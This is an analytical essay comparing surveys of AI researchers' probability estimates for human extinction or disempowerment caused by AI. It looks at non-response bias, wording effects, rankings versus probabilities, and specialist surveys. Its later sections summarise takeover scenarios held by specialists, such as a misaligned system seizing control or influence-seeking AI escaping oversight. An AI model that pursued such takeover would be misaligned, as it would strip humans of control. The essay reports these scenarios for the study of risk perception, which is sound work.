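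So worried activists didn't produce the 5% median. But excluding worried respondents doesn't correct for sceptics who never replied, and there is much less evidence about them. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve people used it, and two said they had declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One feared that the results would strengthen calls to slow AI down, and the other that distant dangers would draw attention away from systemic problems. From this, Grace very loosely estimates that opinion might account for around 10% of refusals. If all of those were sceptics who would have answered near zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the 51% in 2024 would fall only slightly, to about 46%, though this estimate relies on just twelve responses.

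Answers to one question in the 2023 survey suggest that many sceptics took part. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% "almost entirely". Those results would be unlikely if most respondents were alarmed about AI.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. If such people are less likely to answer a survey about AI's future, ESPAI's figures are too high, though in ESPAI the gap between respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had thought a little was modest. Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's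 potential. Such optimism would probably make forecast dates earlier, but its effect on estimates of catastrophe isn't obvious.

A strongly self-selected sample looks quite different from ESPAI's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about AI risk, and their median answer before it began fell in the 40–60% band. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap between their answers and ESPAI's.

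On balance, people worried about AI are probably somewhat over-represented among respondents. Correcting for this would probably change the median but not eliminate the concern. A better test would be to choose a few hundred invitees at random and follow up with them until most had answered. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50. That may not be enough, because the survey team reported in the forum thread that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

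### When the narrower question gets the higher answer

In 2023 the median estimate was 10% for disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, but 5% for disempowerment caused by future AI advances in general. A reader in the forum thread pointed out that this looks nonsensical, because the narrower outcome is part of the general one and so can't be more likely. Anyone who gave both answers would be contradicting themselves.

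Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual is known to have made this mistake. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so if everyone's answers were coherent, the group asked the general question should have given answers at least as high as the group asked about loss of control, apart from chance. Instead, its mean answer was lower (16.2% against 19.4%), and a smaller share of the group gave at least 10% (47% against 51%).

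Chance could explain some of this gap. With 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other, a gap of four percentage points or more would turn up about one time in eleven even if the wording made no difference. The medians exaggerate the gap because 47% and 51% fall on either side of one half. But the much smaller 2022 groups differed in the same direction, so the wording probably does have an effect of a few points. Perhaps naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine, but ESPAI can't show why the effect exists.

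This weakens one of Grace's arguments. She reasons that if people give at least 5% to a narrower version of the question, such as the one limited to 100 years, the group must think the overall risk is at least 5%. This follows only if the answers are coherent. The same reasoning applied to the control question would imply a median of at least 10% for the general question, but AI Impacts measured 5%. The surveys do support the weaker claim that every wording so far has produced a median of at least 5%.

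Respondents paid some attention to the question's wording. Adding the 100-year limit lowered the share who gave at least a 10% chance from 47% to 41%. A time limit should lower the estimates, and this drop was larger than chance would usually produce.

### All tasks or all occupations

Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will overtake people. In 2023 respondents as a group gave an even chance of HLMI, which covers every *task*, by 2047, and of "full automation of labour", which covers every *occupation*, by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come before HLMI or very soon after it, but respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024.

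Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The full automation question came after people had forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about that occupation may have led them to give a later date. Respondents may also not think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks.

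The format of a question can affect the answers even when its substance stays the same. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, and others for the probability of HLMI by a given year. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, while the second group's answers implied 34 years.

Analysts must also use judgement when they process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Reporting a single year also leaves out how uncertain people are. An automatically generated summary of a forum post, *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, puts the median expert's chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and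 80% by 2103.

The medians for the extinction questions agree much better than the dates do, which Grace counts as a sign of robustness. But the extinction questions are near-copies of one another, with most of the same words, the same kind of number as an answer and the same place in the survey. The two automation questions differ in their lead-in as well as their wording. Nobody knows how much the extinction answers would move if people first had to, for example, list all the ways humanity might survive a powerful AI system. Judging by the dates, changing the lead-in could affect the answers more than rewording the question.

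### Whether 5% means 5%

People rarely have to distinguish a 1 in 20 chance from a 1 in 20,000 chance. If a survey asks them for a percentage, they may think in whole numbers between 0 and 100 and type a small one to mean only "unlikely".

An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in their 2023 report on the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, suggests that the way a question is asked can change the answers enormously. As Grace and colleagues describe it, the researchers varied how they asked lay people with college degrees to estimate existential risk from AI. Some people first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. A drop of six full orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

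Grace gives four replies in the *FAQ*. First, someone whose real guess is 0.0001% but who feels they must type a whole number should type 0 or 1, so it's hard to see why they would type 5. Second, many people answered 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if they meant those numbers while everyone who answered around 5% meant something minuscule. Third, she knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and even if it is real, the "1 in X" answers may not be the better ones. Fourth, people who have thought a lot about AI's effects must have come across other rare events in the process, yet their estimates are no lower than other people's.

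The point about high answers is the most convincing. According to Hanania, the 75th percentile in the 2024 round was 25%, and a respondent who meant one in a million would not enter 25%. This objection therefore does little to weaken the estimate of how many researchers have serious worries.

The other replies have gaps. The reply about whole numbers assumes that people have a precise guess in mind and then round it. The experiment suggests instead that many have no number in mind until they see the question's scale, and then pick one that seems low on that scale. On a percentage scale, 5% is a natural choice. One reader of the 2023 results suspected that many people put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". Some people who have thought a lot about the subject did so because they were already worried, which could hide any tendency for thinking to lower the numbers.

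Grace is right, though, that there is no more reason to believe the "1 in X" answers than the percentages. Showing people the odds of death by lightning gives them a very low number to start from, and lightning may not be a useful comparison for a technology nobody has built yet. AI researchers are also more used to probabilities than most graduates, so the effect may be smaller among them. AI Impacts could test this by giving the "1 in X" version to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents. Until someone does, it's best to read an individual answer of 5% as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and not to draw conclusions from the difference between 5% and 1%.

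### Whether the questions invite alarm

Dietterich complained in Scientific American that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected especially to being told to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any result based on such an assumption could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

An answer that assumes high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist isn't a forecast of what will happen, so the criticism of how people use the results is fair. But the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the numbers. The three extinction questions don't include it, and their mean answers were higher than the mean for the impact question, which does include it.

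The order of the questions also gives some protection against priming. Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. The anonymised data are public, so anyone could compare the two halves' answers to the impact question to see whether an early mention of extinction matters. That comparison wouldn't settle whether asking about extinction at all makes it seem more likely.

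Some critics also point to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with its resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace answers that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias only to produce a biased survey. She has also written a well-known piece against the case for AI extinction risk. The funding very likely helps explain why the survey covers extinction, but it is a poor explanation of the answers, since the wording is public and the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance.

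Mitchell's stronger criticism is that AI Impacts doesn't invite authors from FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Many researchers who study the present harms of AI publish there, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Van Erven, the respondent who regretted taking part, calls it a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Adding four venues in 2023 changed the results little, but those were technical venues like the original two. Adding the ethics conferences might lower the figures slightly, and would also change the population surveyed from people who build AI systems to people who build or study them.

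Dietterich also doubts that most respondents do anything like a careful risk analysis. Grace mostly agrees, calling the answers rough estimates that should prompt more dedicated analysis. A commenter in the forum thread considered this a bigger problem than non-response, arguing that typical machine-learning researchers haven't thought hard about AI's long-term effects and that the survey records their intuitive reaction. If this objection is right, the survey still measures opinion, but its numbers are much weaker evidence about the actual risk.

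### How much of the figure is extinction

The survey asked about extinction *or* similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, so it doesn't support the headlines from early 2024 that said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace lists this ambiguity among the survey's most serious limitations. She thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those other disasters.

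If she is right, the surveys are weaker evidence about extinction and stronger evidence about disempowerment than headline writers assumed, though they still don't give a figure for either. AI Impacts could ask a random group of respondents about extinction alone without lengthening the survey. Subtracting their mean answer from the mean answer to the combined question would then give an estimate for disempowerment without extinction. This wouldn't work with medians, and it requires people to answer both questions coherently, which the results for the control question give some reason to doubt.

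## Surveys that ask about agreement or concern instead of a probability

Some surveys ask AI researchers whether they agree with a statement, which risk on a list is the biggest, or what worries them most, instead of asking for a probability. The answers depend on more than how likely respondents think an outcome is.

When a survey asks whether it is plausible that AI could cause some disaster, a respondent's answer depends on how likely they think the disaster is and how likely something must be before they call it plausible. Someone who puts the chance at 3% and calls anything above 1% plausible will agree. A colleague who puts it at 8% but sets the threshold at 20% will disagree, despite thinking the disaster more likely. If the share who agree rises from one year to the next, respondents may have raised their estimates, or they may just have lowered their thresholds.

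A ranking shows the order of someone's concerns but not their size. Someone who thinks every risk from AI is negligible can still rank one first. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He also argues that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown, but that is a separate claim, because someone could share his ranking and still give a takeover a 10% chance.

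When respondents answer an open question, such as "What worries you most?", they are in effect ranking their concerns without a list to choose from, so their answers depend on what comes to mind as well as on what they believe.

### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed opinions on controversial issues among people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

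This outcome is less extreme than the one in ESPAI's extinction questions, since many people might survive a nuclear war and eventually rebuild. The cause is narrower, though. If terrorists designed a plague with an AI system's help, it isn't clear that a decision made by AI would have caused the deaths.

In ESPAI's 2022 round, conducted at around the same time, 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. Whether NLP researchers were less worried than other AI researchers depends on what they meant by "plausible". If they meant a chance of at least 10%, the two groups were fairly close. If they meant at least 1%, the NLP researchers were much less worried, and if they meant "more likely than not", they were far more worried. The word could mean any of these, and different respondents probably used it differently.

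Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how the rest of the field would answer, and some predictions were far off. NLP researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practical problems. Respondents split almost evenly on the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. ESPAI could also ask respondents to predict their colleagues' answers. If researchers are often wrong about what their colleagues think, one researcher's impression of "what the field believes" is a poor substitute for a survey.

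Improve the News reported the 36% figure under the headline "36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe", and one of the two opinions printed below it described a third of researchers as "warning" of a major catastrophe. But researchers can agree that a catastrophe is plausible without fearing it, and answering someone else's survey question is at most a weak warning.

### What worries AI researchers most

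The largest survey of this kind is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London (UCL). The UCL team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024. In the summer of 2024 they emailed a random 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of those invited. The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey.

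The sample is broader than ESPAI's. It includes people who develop AI methods, scientists who apply AI in other fields, and social scientists who study its effects. About three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

The best-known result comes from the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 people.

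That category doesn't contain everyone who was worried about losing control of advanced AI. Several others cover closely related worries:

| Category | Share of answers | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Making "high-stakes decisions" with AI that may not share our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
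| Safety | 1.6% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" |

These add up to 12%. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because one answer could go into up to three categories, so some people will be counted twice. It can't be lower than 4%, the size of the largest category. Some of these answers, though, may have had nothing to do with catastrophe. For a comparison with ESPAI, whose question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, the 3.4% is too narrow and the 12% is probably too broad.

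The number of categories also makes each worry look rare. Even malicious use came first for only about one person in ten. The 3.4% figure doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about existential risk, just as the 8.8% figure for misinformation doesn't show that they are unconcerned about misinformation. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 83% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, disinformation was among the three most popular choices when people could tick as many harms as they liked from a list.

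O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the open answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. Some certainly do, such as the respondent who was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI" but about people using much stupider systems for their own benefit. But 51% of respondents in the same survey agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, which doesn't fit well with that conclusion. The survey didn't define AGI, and the term needn't mean superintelligence, but people who expect AGI presumably don't think AI will remain an ordinary technology forever.

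Only 5% of respondents who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment first, though this was higher than the 1% among those who didn't. Those who considered AGI inevitable were also more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and much less likely to name hype as a worry (2% against 10%).

### How 3% and 10% can both be true

At first sight, ESPAI's 10% median from 2024 seems hard to reconcile with 3% of researchers being most worried about existential risk.

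A researcher might be almost certain that AI-generated misinformation is already damaging elections, and also give AI a 10% chance of permanently disempowering humanity at some point. Asked what worries them most, they might say misinformation, because it is happening now, they see it every week, and they may feel able to do something about it. That answer is consistent with their 10% estimate because it shows where their worry is greatest, not how likely they think disempowerment is.

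Conversely, a researcher who gives extinction only a 1% chance would still name existential risk first if they reasoned that 1% of eight billion lives is 80 million, and that no other danger from AI comes close. So the 3% depends on how people weigh the size of a disaster against how near and how certain it is, and isn't a count of the people who think existential catastrophe most likely.

The same reasoning applies to groups, though less securely. If 1,000 researchers gave answers matching both surveys, 510 would see at least a 10% chance of something like extinction (51% in ESPAI), and 34 would name existential risk (3.4% in the UCL survey). Even if all 34 were among the 510, 14 in 15 of the 510 would be more worried about something else. With the broad 12% figure, it would still be at least three in four.

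It is believable that people who answered exactly 10% are more worried about bias, jobs or privacy, but this is harder to believe of people with much higher estimates. In ESPAI, 26% gave at least a 25% chance, or 260 of the imaginary thousand, while at most 120 named any of the worries in the table. At least 140 people would therefore think there is at least a one-in-four chance of humanity losing everything, or nearly everything, and still worry more about these other problems.

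Some people may really feel that way, since few of us worry in proportion to probability times harm. Some may also have meant a disaster that O'Donovan and colleagues put in a different category, such as an engineered plague, which would count as malicious use. The samples also differ, since UCL's includes many people from outside the main machine-learning conferences, and non-response could have skewed either survey. And some of ESPAI's high answers may be numbers that people gave when asked but didn't believe firmly enough to affect what they worry about. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes. The last one matters because it would make the credences a poor guide to what researchers would support or do.

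### Weighing risks against benefits

In the UCL survey, 54% of respondents said AI has more benefits than risks overall, 33% said the two were roughly equal and 9% said the risks were greater, according to Tech Brew (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues compare these results with a 2023 survey of the British public, in which 28% thought the risks were greater.

These answers are harder to reconcile with ESPAI than the 3% is. If half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of something like extinction, and only 9% think the risks outweigh the benefits, then about four in ten must see at least that much risk and still think the benefits are at least as large. Anyone who thinks extinction would far outweigh any benefit would find that strange.

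Perhaps most people don't calculate it that way. The question doesn't mention extinction or any date, so respondents may have thought of the AI they use at work. They may also have compared how likely good and bad effects are, without weighing how good or bad those effects would be. If so, the two surveys' results are quite consistent, because 68% of ESPAI's respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

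Asking about the balance of risks and benefits also fails to distinguish people who expect a lot of both from people who expect little of either, since both could answer "roughly equal". Bao, Calice and Brossard avoided this in a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists by measuring perceived risks and benefits separately and then looking for groups of people with similar answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. The scientists were also more likely than the public to be simply positive (21% against 4%) and less likely to be sceptical (10% against 25%). This fits ESPAI's finding that most respondents put some probability on both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

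The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with the American public has less to do with extinction. Pew asked how positive people felt about AI's effects on various aspects of society and who should be responsible for governing it. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. People might want regulation to protect privacy or jobs, so we can't infer much from this about how likely they think a catastrophe is.

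A smaller survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has a similar limitation. In it, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, but this doesn't show how much risk they would accept. The survey also found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People who hold this view could still expect better methods to arrive in time to cause a catastrophe this century, so the result doesn't show that they see little danger.

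### The October 2026 poll

The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech.ro reports that all of them had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints, and that 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. The article doesn't say how Cybernews found them or how many people it invited.

On the pace of frontier development, 39.2% wanted it slower, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current speed. The first two figures add up to 54.9%, so this is very probably the survey that Sandle reported on in November. That report's "stopping" is a strong word for a temporary pause, which only about one in six supported. Even with a random sample, a result of 55% from about 100 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it can't establish that a majority of AI researchers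 want a slowdown or pause.

The poll is useful here because it put several kinds of question to the same people, including one that asked for a probability. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is about the same as the 41% on ESPAI's 100-year question in 2023, even though Cybernews asked after the AI security incidents of summer 2026 and "catastrophe" could include much milder events than extinction. The comparison shows no sign of a surge in worry, but a poll this small could easily miss one.

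The answers to the other questions look quite different:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century | At least 10% | More than 40% |
| Could a self-improving system pose a major risk to humanity within five years? | Very plausible | 30.4% |
| The same question | Somewhat plausible | 33.3% |
| Biggest risk over the next ten years | Misuse by people | 37.9% |
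| The same question | Structural effects, such as concentrated power | 28.2% |
| The same question | AI systems with goals their designers didn't intend | 20.4% |
| AI's long-run effect on humanity | Very or fairly good | 48.5% |
| The same question | Extremely negative | 9.7% |

About one in ten respondents expected an extremely negative long-run effect, while more than four in ten gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. At least three in ten must therefore have given it that chance without expecting an extremely negative effect. These answers are consistent, because someone who gives an outcome a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen.

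Similarly, at least two in ten respondents gave catastrophe a chance of 10% or more but didn't choose unintended goals as the biggest risk. Some of them may have expected misuse to cause the catastrophe, since Cybernews's examples of misuse included biological weapons as well as disinformation. This pattern, which appears here within a single group of people, would explain the gap between UCL's 3% and ESPAI's 10%.

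The share naming unintended goals was also several times larger than in the UCL survey, where 4.0% named alignment and control and 3.4% existential risk. The difference in format alone could account for much of this gap. Cybernews offered a short list of broad categories, while UCL's respondents answered in their own words and O'Donovan and colleagues divided the answers among 51 headings. Seeing misaligned AI on a short list also reminds people of it. Opinion may also have shifted in the two years between the surveys.

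Alliancy's headline is that researchers mainly fear how people will use AI. Misuse was the most common choice, but more than six in ten respondents didn't choose it. The article opens by reporting that almost two-thirds consider a major risk within five years plausible. That answer was conditional on AI becoming able to improve itself, but the article mentions the condition only later, and only for the 30.4% who found the risk very plausible. Someone who thinks such AI is decades away could call the scenario plausible and still see little danger in the next five years.

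### Which measure answers which question

Only a question that asks for a probability can show how likely researchers think it is that AI will permanently disempower humanity, even if the answers are rough. A government deciding whether to let companies build a certain kind of system would want to know whether informed people put the chance of disaster at one in ten or one in a million, and it can't learn this from how many of them put disaster at the top of a list.

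An open question is better for finding out what researchers think about unprompted, and which problems they might want funders and regulators to deal with first. It also avoids Dietterich's objection in Scientific American that asking for the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues make a related objection to ESPAI, that it treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. The first criticism is fair, since people who are good at building AI systems may not be good at forecasting their effects. The second is less convincing, because two people who answer 1% and 50% reveal a large disagreement that would be hidden if both named misinformation as their main worry.

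In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, published by RAi UK, the UCL team answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". But the survey asked what worried researchers most, not whether this threat concerned them, and a researcher can be very concerned about a danger that comes second or third. The team also writes that the answers are valuable for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions of risk, not as predictions, which is a good reason not to use the 3% to dismiss ESPAI's figures.

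People who want to raise the alarm make different mistakes with the probabilities. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His description, like the headlines of early 2024, leaves out disempowerment. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton 2024) instead understates the average by reporting ESPAI's 5% median from 2023 as the mean. The actual mean was more than three times as high.

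Researchers could both rank the risks and estimate their size by asking for the probability of serious harm from each one. The MIT Delphi study did this for catastrophes by 2030. Its experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% from AI acquiring dangerous capabilities and 12.8% from false information, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. UCL's respondents, a different group, named misinformation far more often than any danger from advanced AI, so the most common worry may not be the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

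## Surveys and public statements of people who work on AI risk

People who work on AI risk usually give higher probabilities of catastrophe than conference authors do. The few surveys of them have all been fairly small, and members of the same community organised each one.

In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Participants estimated how likely various dangers, including wars, pandemics and nanotechnology, were to kill large numbers of people before 2100. For superintelligent AI, the median answer was 10% for at least a million deaths, 5% for at least a billion, and 5% for human extinction. Participants apparently thought that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank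 answers, but some participants may have meant them as zero, which would make the published medians too high. The questionnaire didn't cover disempowerment, and few participants can have specialised in AI risk, since hardly anybody did at the time.

### Two surveys of one community

Two later surveys went to overlapping groups of specialists within about a year of each other. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers, mostly at a dozen organisations that work on AI safety or governance, and published the results in 2021. They received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%, which was several times ESPAI's. Respondents estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This definition includes catastrophes that people survive but cause by using AI badly.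 The median was 10% and the mean 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%, so on average respondents placed about half of the risk more than 50 years away.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed about 117 people who worked at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI or the funder Open Philanthropy, or who had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people (38%) replied. The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

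The median answer to Carlier and colleagues' question was only a third of the median answer to Bensinger's question about intentions, even though Carlier and colleagues' question also covers war and deliberate misuse and so should have drawn higher answers.

The mix of respondents explains part of the gap. MIRI is the most pessimistic of these organisations, and its staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, against one of 43 in Carlier and colleagues' survey. Leaving out those five would lower Bensinger's mean only from 40% to about 35%, though MIRI staff may have raised it more than this if many of the people who named no employer also worked there. The answer format may have mattered too. Bensinger's respondents typed a number, while Carlier and colleagues' respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger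 thinks such a list leads people to see low answers as normal. He acknowledges that his survey could have pushed answers up, since it grew out of a public argument in which he had taken the pessimistic side.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. But if a different invitation list, wording and format can move the median estimate of people who work on AI risk from 10% to 30%, their estimates aren't much more stable than those of conference authors.

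Answers also differed widely between organisations. On the question about intentions, the median was 70% among the MIRI staff and 26% among everyone else who named an employer. The median among OpenAI's respondents was also 26%. Only five of MIRI's 17 invitees identified themselves, so the rest may have held milder views. Individual answers ranged from 2% to more than 95%.

Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his question about research. Only 11 of the 19 who fitted that description (58%) did. He knew his field well but misjudged its views, as did the NLP researchers who guessed at their colleagues' opinions in 2022.

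Bensinger's figures are hard to use as estimates of permanent disempowerment, because the future could be drastically worse than it might have been even if people stayed in charge. One respondent wondered whether the question was about a destroyed world or a wonderful one that could have been better still, and tried to give an answer between the two. Another answered 50% but said that a narrower reading would give something like 15%.

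### Leaders at a 2026 summit

The most recent and most relevant survey was taken in February 2026 at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who allowed the organisers to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

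The wording has a deadline and omits the word "severe", which ESPAI uses, so it matches permanent disempowerment this century more closely than any ESPAI question does. But it doesn't mention AI, so nuclear war and engineered pandemics also count. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The 25% is therefore an upper limit on what the median respondent would have said about AI alone.

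Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment is. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a deliberate handover to AI successors that kept many human values as disempowerment. Bales describes these borderline cases, which affected respondents' answers here.

| Survey | Replies | Outcome | Time limit | Median | Mean |
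|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction through superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% | – |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
| The same survey | As above | As above | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Far less valuable future through too little safety research | None | 20% | 30% |
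| The same survey | As above | Far less valuable future through AI not doing what its deployers intended | None | 30% | 40% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 published | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The figures in the table rise from 5% to 25%, but both the questions and the people surveyed changed, so the rise doesn't show a trend. The gap between specialists and conference authors is smaller than it first looks. The Summit median is two and a half times the 10% median for ESPAI's general question in 2024, but the Summit mean is less than twice ESPAI's, and the Summit figures include dangers other than AI.

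Some readers of the Summit results objected to the guest list. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a cluster of ideas that he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another said the Summit should have included leading critics of the consensus from several groups, including MIRI, the campaign to pause AI, and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of these groups had decent representation. More guests from MIRI and the pause campaign would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it, so the net effect of a wider guest list is unclear.

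### The routes specialists have in mind

Carlier and colleagues mainly wanted to know how specialists expected a catastrophe to happen. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused one and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. In one scenario, a single superintelligent system with the wrong goals takes control. In another, many systems that have learned to seek influence slip out of human control. The remaining three are a slow drift in which AI pursues whatever is easy to measure, a war that AI makes worse, and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed a lot about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

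*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 specialists. Seven accepted some version of the scenario in which a misaligned system seizes power, and two rejected it. The interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone, so the other eight may have had a view on it too.

Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the story, pointed out that language models usually grasp what people mean from a few words, whereas the systems in the classic argument take instructions disastrously literally. He thought AI might still take over, but only if a human told it to. Daniel Filan imagined an economy that hardly needed people, with humans eventually confined to something like a wildlife reserve, perhaps Australia. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems that can't reliably follow social and legal rules would destroy trust in banks, courts and other institutions, and that societies might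 never rebuild it.

In the reserve Filan describes, people survive but are clearly permanently disempowered. The collapse Hadfield describes might not count as disempowerment, since nobody would rule over the people who went back to growing their own food. Two specialists could both report a 20% chance of existential catastrophe with these very different futures in mind.

Several interviewees had to be pushed to describe a concrete scenario, and four leaned strongly towards thinking that events will be too complicated to describe in one. This is a reason to be cautious about their probabilities, though not a decisive one. A doctor can be confident that an elderly patient will die within ten years without knowing the cause, but only because doctors have seen many such patients, and the interviewees have no comparable experience to draw on.

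The Summit survey suggests that concern about human misuse of power has grown. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they wanted slightly fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. These answers concern where extra resources would help most, so they don't show that respondents think a human takeover is more likely. Some respondents had read memos arguing for this shift before they answered.

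### Figures from named people

Public statements are weaker evidence than even a small survey. A survey has a fixed question and a known list of invitees. People who make public statements choose whether to speak and which outcomes to give probabilities for, and journalists choose whom to quote.

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Hubinger wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. This became the most quoted figure of the year. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he called this his personal view, not Anthropic's, and later added that the risk from today's models was low, so his figure is about systems that nobody has built yet.

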